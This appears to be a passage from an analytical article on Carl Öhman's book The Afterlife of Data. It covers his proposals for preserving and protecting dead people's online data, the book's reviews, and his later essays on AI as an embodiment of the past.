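Öhman welcomes the gift but doubts that anyone can repeat it. He calls a public world archive "a dead end", as Wink quotes him. He and Aggarwal had explained why Facebook would be a much harder case than Twitter. Twitter accounts were public, whereas many Facebook profiles are visible only to friends and contain more sensitive information. The data also give Facebook more of an advantage over its competitors, so it has less reason to part with them.

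The failure of one library's project does not prove that a better-funded archive would fail. A stronger objection, which follows from Öhman's own argument about power, is that a government that held everybody's private messages could do more harm with them than Musk can with old tweets.

Öhman prefers many overlapping archives, run by different institutions for different purposes. He and Watson cited Software Heritage, which preserves the source code of computer programs. It seeks partners in government, business, universities and civil society so that no single institution's failure can destroy the collection. But people publish much of that code for others to use, whereas each additional copy of private messages increases the risk of a leak.

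### What companies and archivists could agree to

Öhman calls what people owe to such records "archeopolitan" duties. He starts from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's view that people can have obligations to strangers all over the world without giving up their local ties, and extends it to strangers in other times. He sees the living as custodians of the records, not their owners, and thinks both the dead and the unborn have claims on them. He cites Edmund Burke, who similarly described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Because these duties fall on everyone, nobody in particular has to carry them out. His other proposals give the task to institutions.

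Öhman and Floridi's *An ethical framework for the digital afterlife industry* takes the rules of the International Council of Museums as its model. Museums display human remains that "are difficult to allocate to a specific owner", in the words of a passage quoted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site. A similar code for the industry would require firms to tell customers how their data may be used or displayed after death, and to keep hate speech and commercial exploitation away from memorialised profiles.

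The firms would have to follow the code, and Floridi and Öhman wanted regulation to back it. That backing is necessary because start-ups selling chatbots of the dead lack the shared profession and reputation that curators have. Öhman said that the museum rules had "proved effective", and the Oxford press release mentioned the return of remains to indigenous peoples. In the United States, though, it took a 1990 law to oblige museums with federal funding to return Native American remains.

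A code also does not settle which data to keep. Shilton reports that Öhman would leave this decision to groups of archivists and historians, coordinated by international heritage organisations. He compared this to a museum consulting several kinds of expert before it clears out part of its collection. Experts would probably choose better than an accountant, but the archive's great attraction was that nobody had decided in advance which lives were important, and a committee would have to make that choice again. It could reduce the problem by keeping a random sample of ordinary profiles alongside those it chose. It would also need a legal right to see the data and stop deletions, or companies could ignore its advice.

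Öhman's most ambitious proposal is a pledge modelled on UNESCO World Heritage. Under the World Heritage Convention of 1972, each state recognises a duty to protect important sites on its territory and pass them on to future generations. States keep their sovereignty but accept that these sites concern the whole international community. Öhman and Aggarwal suggested that technology companies make a similar agreement about their archives, which they could continue to use. Öhman told Uppsala University that the pyramids stand on Egyptian territory, but nobody is allowed to rebuild or destroy them.

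The Egyptian state, with its police and courts, is the main thing stopping a developer from demolishing a pyramid. The World Heritage Convention binds Egypt, and Egypt binds everyone on its territory, but a company pledge has no comparable authority to enforce it. Even for states, the sanctions are weak. UNESCO's World Heritage Committee removed Dresden's Elbe Valley from the list in 2009 because the city was building a bridge across it, and the city finished the bridge anyway.

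Companies would be bound only by their own consent, and they change hands far more easily than states do. Öhman and Aggarwal thought the agreement could be formal or informal, like the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth. If Twitter's managers had signed such a promise in 2010, it probably would not have restrained Musk after 2022. A buyer in an insolvency might not feel bound either. The pledge would also leave the #MeToo problem unsolved, because a company can preserve an archive and still deny access to it. Öhman and Aggarwal admitted that the heritage label did not settle who would have access, and they regarded preservation as a first step.

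### Rights that someone could enforce

Two other proposals rely on law. Öhman and Aggarwal took the idea of information fiduciaries from the American legal scholar Jack Balkin. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must act in the interests of the person who relies on them. If the law made Facebook a fiduciary, the company could not sell a dead woman's messages to her enemies merely because they offered the highest price. Courts could enforce this duty if the law let relatives or a public authority sue on her behalf.

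A fiduciary, however, owes loyalty to the user rather than to historians. If a user wanted her data destroyed, a loyal company would presumably destroy them. The proposal would protect people like Kafka, who wanted his manuscripts burned, from people like Max Brod, who published them anyway.

Öhman also wants data protection law to give rights to the dead. Some European countries already do this in part: Denmark extends protection to the dead person for ten years, while Spain and Italy give rights to the next of kin. The choice matters when a family disagrees with the person who died. If a father wanted his messages kept private, giving the right to his daughter instead of to him may let her read them.

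Ten years is also short compared with copyright, which in the European Union lasts seventy years after an author's death. The legal scholar Edina Harbinja has explored extending copyright to protect the privacy of the dead. Copyright currently covers a person's letters and photographs, but not the searches and locations that companies record.

Stronger rights for the dead could make the archive smaller. European law generally requires companies to delete living people's personal data when it is no longer needed, with exceptions for archives in the public interest. If lawmakers simply extended these rules to the dead, companies would have both a legal and a commercial reason to delete old profiles. Any new law would therefore need its own provision for archives.

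Öhman and Aggarwal did not expect such laws soon, because the dead have little political influence and national rules fit poorly with a global network. In the meantime, they wanted Facebook to state in its terms of service what it would do with dead users' data if it closed, and to promise not to sell the data against those users' interests. This is their least ambitious suggestion, but it may be easier to enforce than a heritage pledge, because terms of service are part of the user's contract, which in Germany passes to the heirs. Those heirs might be able to sue if Facebook broke its promise.

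## Reviews, translations and Öhman's later work, 2024 to 2026

Most reviewers liked the book. According to the publisher's page, The Economist picked it as one of its best books of 2024, and Nature called it "stimulating, sometimes spooky" in a year-end selection of short reviews. Öhman's CV instead calls the Nature selection "Nature's top 10 books of 2024" and adds a place on The Guardian's list. A 2026 biography from Berlin Science Week also mentions The Guardian, but the publisher's page does not, although it quotes more than a dozen other outlets and writers.

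TIM press published a Croatian translation by Marko Maras in 2025, and Ediciones Godot published a Spanish edition in 2026. In 2025 Öhman also won Uppsala University's Oscar Prize for young researchers and the Research Grand Prix, a Swedish contest in which researchers explain their work in under four minutes. Neither prize was specifically for the book.

Some of the scholarly praise comes from people close to the argument. Floridi, who called the book "theoretically rich", supervised the thesis behind it, and Stokes, who called it "clear-eyed", supplied its distinction between selves and persons. Specialists less close to the argument also reviewed the book. The Journal of Anthropological Research published a review in 2025, and the Indian weekly Mainstream published Tanya Goyal's *Review of Ohman, Carl, The Afterlife of Data* (2025). In the Netherlands, Van Bussel Document Services published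 *The Data's Afterlife* (2024). Shilton, an information scholar at the University of Maryland, raised the hardest question for Öhman.

### Whether anyone notices the dead

Öhman believes that the way people live with their dead defines a civilisation, and that the return of the dead online must therefore change ours. Shilton found the book "compulsively readable" but did not accept this argument. Despite its examples of tweets from the dead and AI re-creations, she was "unconvinced that the digital dead are manifestly present in the digital sphere".

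The book contains a possible answer, in which Öhman asks readers how often they may have come across a dead person's posts without knowing it (421). That might show that the dead are present, but it does not support the larger claim, since it is hard to see how a presence nobody notices could transform a civilisation.

Öhman is more convincing when he argues, on The Page 99 Test, that the trade in dead people's data concerns everyone who uses the internet, including those who want nothing to do with chatbots or online memorials. This gives everyone an interest in the rules governing that trade, which is enough to support his political proposals.

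Shilton also distrusted his forecasts. She was glad that he dismissed uploaded minds and sentient machines, but thought it "dicey" to predict even the futures he considers plausible, such as platforms where huge numbers of bots keep posting for dead users. Some of his figures support her caution. The publisher expects about two billion people to die in the next thirty years. In Osano's podcast interview *The Data Privacy of the Dead & Critiquing the Digital Divine*, Öhman said that two and a half billion would die in that time and leave "huge heaps of data" behind. About 60 million people die each year, and the number is rising, so both figures are roughly the total number of deaths, including those of people who have hardly ever been online.

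### Facebook and the chatbots

In 2026, 421's reviewer called the book "somewhat outdated" because one of its predictions had already come true. Öhman had expected that interactive agents would soon be able to act like dead people.

The criticism is fair about the technology, some of which existed when the book came out. Inside Higher Ed mentioned the artist Laurie Anderson, who was writing songs with a chatbot based on the lyrics and interviews of her late husband, Lou Reed. She told The Guardian that she did not think she was talking to him. But Öhman's main question about chatbots is who may make and sell them, and their spread makes that question more pressing.

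Öhman is surprisingly relaxed about the chatbots that imitate the dead. Simon Ings reports in The Spectator Australia that Öhman asks why a talking imitation should be more shocking than a photograph on the mantelpiece, since people got used to photographs. 421's reviewer found it bold of him not to mind that mourning might never end, and thought that the internet's general lack of endings keeps people childish. The comparison with photographs has a weakness, because a chatbot, unlike a photograph, can speak as a dead husband to persuade his widow to renew her subscription.

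The reviewer for 421 also found the book too centred on Facebook, with only a passing mention of TikTok, Instagram or LinkedIn. The reviewer asked, "Who still uses Facebook?" but conceded that no other company had looked after the dead so well. About three billion people still use Facebook. Öhman and Watson also published a follow-up study of Instagram in 2022, and in the Osano interview Öhman talked about step counts, connected cars and refrigerators.

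Öhman's claim that every business with personal data will end up holding dead people's data does not depend on Facebook, but his explanation of why a company might keep that data does, at least in part. Facebook benefits when mourners return to a dead person's profile. Mourners don't return to records such as step counts, so this reason becomes weaker as Öhman moves further from social networks.

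The reviewer's last practical worry was that the environmental impact of storage might become an obstacle. Letting experts select what to keep, as Öhman prefers, would at least reduce that impact.

### Vague solutions and living users

Shawn Wen, who reviewed the book for Bloomberg, found its solutions vague and thought the abuse of living users' data was more urgent. Other reviewers also found the solutions vague. 421 wrote that the recommendations "may feel insufficient", and Shilton, more kindly, called them "high-level ideas for action".

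According to 421, Öhman defends himself by saying that he set out to warn of a problem, not to solve it. The reviewer considered this "a bit of a trick", which is somewhat fair because the last chapter has a section called "What Is to Be Done?".

He gave Osano a more radical answer. He said that states make markets possible, so they should change how companies produce technology instead of only adding rules afterwards. He compared the present situation to a society that has sold all its roads to a handful of corporations and now asks them for permission to walk. He suggested open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify, as an alternative. This proposal is no more precise than a voluntary heritage pledge. Making the code free would not cover the cost of storing a billion profiles, and somebody would still have to decide who may read them.

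Öhman has a better reply to the second complaint, that the privacy of the dead is "inextricably linked to the privacy of the living". A company that has no data about a woman might still track her through the data her dead relatives and friends left behind. He also imagines a firm that buys a dead father's data and asks his children to pay either for a chatbot of him or for the firm not to make one.

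Öhman called this "an entirely legal thing to do", which is too strong. Demanding money with such a threat could count as blackmail in many countries, and a few European states give the dead some protection. European law also covers part of the tracking problem, because information about a living daughter is her personal data even when it is in her dead father's messages.

Both examples involve living victims, so they do not really contradict Wen's order of priorities. They suggest that laws to protect the living will have a gap if they don't cover the dead. Öhman could add that a deleted archive cannot be recovered, so a society that waits until it has solved every problem of the living may have nothing left to preserve.

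Privacy protections for the living can even shrink the archive. Öhman told Osano that many organisations delete data because they fear breaking European privacy law. At the school where his wife works, he said, a parent's request for every email that mentions a child can take three teachers a whole day. Large technology companies have the staff to comply and keep their data, but smaller organisations often find it easier to delete theirs.

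### How much dignity data deserve

The reviewer for 421 admired the idea of an informational corpse but thought Öhman went too far in comparing it to the dignity of a living person. The reviewer still preferred linking digital remains to privacy and identity to treating them as property.

Öhman can answer that he compares the data of the dead to a dead body, which has far fewer claims than a living person. Ings points out that people burn their dead, bury them or leave them to vultures, and in each case the survivors feel they have shown respect. He suggests that deletion could be "a sort of digital cremation". If so, the duty to treat data with dignity is quite modest, and most people could accept it.

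But Öhman also writes that digital remains "are the dead, an informational corpse constitutive of a personal identity", and the reviewer in 421 takes him to mean that people stay alive for as long as their information does. Taken literally, this would mean that closing a dead aunt's account is more like killing her than cremating her. The reviewer is right to object to this stronger version.

By contrast, Shilton, the specialist, found the comparison with a corpse convincing and accepted the philosophy, but doubted the sociology. 421's reviewer doubted some of the philosophy, though not the claim that people now coexist with the dead. Ings, writing for a magazine, called Öhman's definition of a person "sensible", so scholars and the press were not generally split in this way. Reviewers on both sides enjoyed the book and wanted more detailed proposals.

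### From control of the past to control by the past

In the book, Öhman worries mostly that companies may control or destroy the records of the dead. He has since turned to what companies build from such records. In *Wherever there is AI there is memory* (2025), an article in the journal *Memory, Mind & Media*, he argues that AI gives the past the power to act in the present. His argument has three parts, which he calls data, synthesis and "anthropomorphized", or human-like, agency.

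Öhman begins with Floridi's definition of a datum, a single piece of data, as *x* being distinct from *y*. A 1 on a disk is informative because it could have been a 0, and silence can be informative because there could have been a sound. Such a difference needs a physical mark, and a mark is always a trace of something that has already happened. Öhman concludes that data are what remains of the past. Even if someone falsely notes on Tuesday that it rained on Monday, the note is still a trace of Tuesday's writing.

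The next step is synthesis, Öhman's term for training. Developers collect and clean enormous amounts of text, divide it into words or parts of words, and adjust a model until it predicts the text well. They then refine its answers with human feedback. Öhman calculated from leaked figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, that one person would need almost 100,000 years to read the training text.

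Öhman compares training an AI model to refining oil. Dead sea creatures become crude oil, crude oil becomes petrol, and petrol moves a car, but there is no single moment when the creatures cease to be there. He thinks the past likewise remains in the finished model. The philosopher Shannon Vallor had described AI as a mirror that reflects the past, whereas Öhman thinks a model consists of the past, as a pancake consists of eggs, milk and flour.

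A book also preserves the past, but it does not answer questions. To explain why AI seems to act, Öhman borrows from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who studied clans that worship a totem, a sacred plant or animal. Durkheim thought the power they felt in the totem was the power of their own group. Other early scholars speculated that gods arose when ancestors became too distant to remember individually and merged into a single figure. A chatbot similarly merges many writers into what feels like one speaker. It need not recall any of them, just as a pianist can keep the skill gained from practice without remembering any particular lesson.

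Öhman admits that his argument does not apply to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying any human games. He leaves open whether AI-generated text counts as a trace of the past, and says he has not solved the logical puzzle of how something past can extend into the present. The exception for AlphaGo Zero has become more important because developers now also train language models by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems, so part of what these models can do comes from their own attempts.

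The comparison with oil also weakens his argument. Dead plankton provide a car's energy, but the driver decides where it goes. Similarly, AI companies choose the training texts and decide which answers to reward. Öhman acknowledges this labour and grants that the machine is not a neutral channel. A model made entirely from old data may therefore still serve its present owner's purposes, and the book's question about corporate power is as important as before.

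### Judges and the dead

Critics usually describe the danger of AI as a struggle between humans and machines, or between powerful and weaker groups. Öhman adds a struggle between the past and the present, and uses the law as an example.

Öhman relies on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who compared judges to authors writing a novel in turns. Each author must fit the new chapter to the earlier ones but also decide where the story should go. Suppose a tenancy law from 1960 protects a tenant's "family", and a judge in 2040 has to decide whether that includes an unmarried partner. Earlier parliaments and judges limit her options, but she can interpret the word for the society she lives in. If she leaves the interpretation to a system trained on old rulings, Öhman argues, those rulings determine how the word is read, and the living no longer govern themselves. He objects to this even if the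 system is unbiased and more accurate than she is.

Dworkin's view fits Öhman's argument awkwardly. He believed that even hard cases usually have a right answer, and imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, with superhuman abilities to find it. A machine that found the best interpretation might have troubled him less than it troubles Öhman. Öhman's case also depends on the belief that it matters who makes a decision, not only whether the decision is right. Many people share this belief, but his account of data does not prove it.

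In *AI isn't the future, it will trap us in the past*, an essay for IAI TV, Öhman describes the result as an order in which "the dead reign over the living". That is an exaggeration at present. He told Osano that today's models learn from data produced in our own lifetimes. But these models will help to train later ones, so somebody using AI in 2090 may in effect be talking to "an amalgamation of your ancestors".

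If he is right, the dead will one day be present to everyone who uses AI. That would answer Shilton much better than unnoticed tweets do. But this is another long-range forecast, and people alive in 2090 will have produced plenty of data of their own.

In the book Öhman wants the living to preserve more of the past, but he now fears that the past will have too much power over them. The two views are compatible as long as people consult the archive and make up their own minds, as historians do. But a company could train its models on the same archive, so anyone who shares both worries would need rules on how companies may use it as well as rules against deleting it.

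### *Gods of Data*

Öhman is developing the comparison with religion in a second book, *Gods of Data*. Uppsala University's *We buy a sense of security from machines* (October 2025) described it as the planned result of his current research. He told Osano that the subtitle was *An Atheist Critique of AI* and that he had almost finished a first draft, with chapters on parenting, love, law and political communication. Neither interview gives a publisher or publication date. His CV lists only a chapter with a similar title, "in press" for a Bloomsbury volume on religion and AI.

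The atheists he has in mind include Ludwig Feuerbach, Friedrich Nietzsche and Sigmund Freud. Öhman reads them as arguing mainly that people should not want a perfect being to solve their problems, even if one existed. In the chapter on parenting he uses Freud's view that belief in God is partly a refusal to grow up. Parents can already ask an app what to say to a screaming toddler, and Öhman fears that they will see themselves as children of an AI that always knows best.

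His main example is a couple who love each other but have begun to argue about how to live. They give an AI counsellor all their data, and it predicts a 98% chance that staying together will end in disaster. It has also already found each of them a more suitable partner. Öhman assumes the prediction is correct but still thinks they would lose something by obeying, because love involves risk and people partly become who they are through the risks they take. In the IAI TV essay he makes a related distinction, taken from Hannah Arendt, between innovation and beginning. He expects AI to become genuinely innovative, but thinks its dominance would weaken people's ability to begin something new.

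The example is moving, but it doesn't show that the couple should avoid the counsellor. Öhman describes a leap of faith as knowing the chances are close to zero and going ahead anyway. By that definition, the couple can only take the leap once they know the odds, and the AI has just told them. They would lose their courage by letting the forecast decide for them, as people can also let a horoscope or a mother's advice decide.
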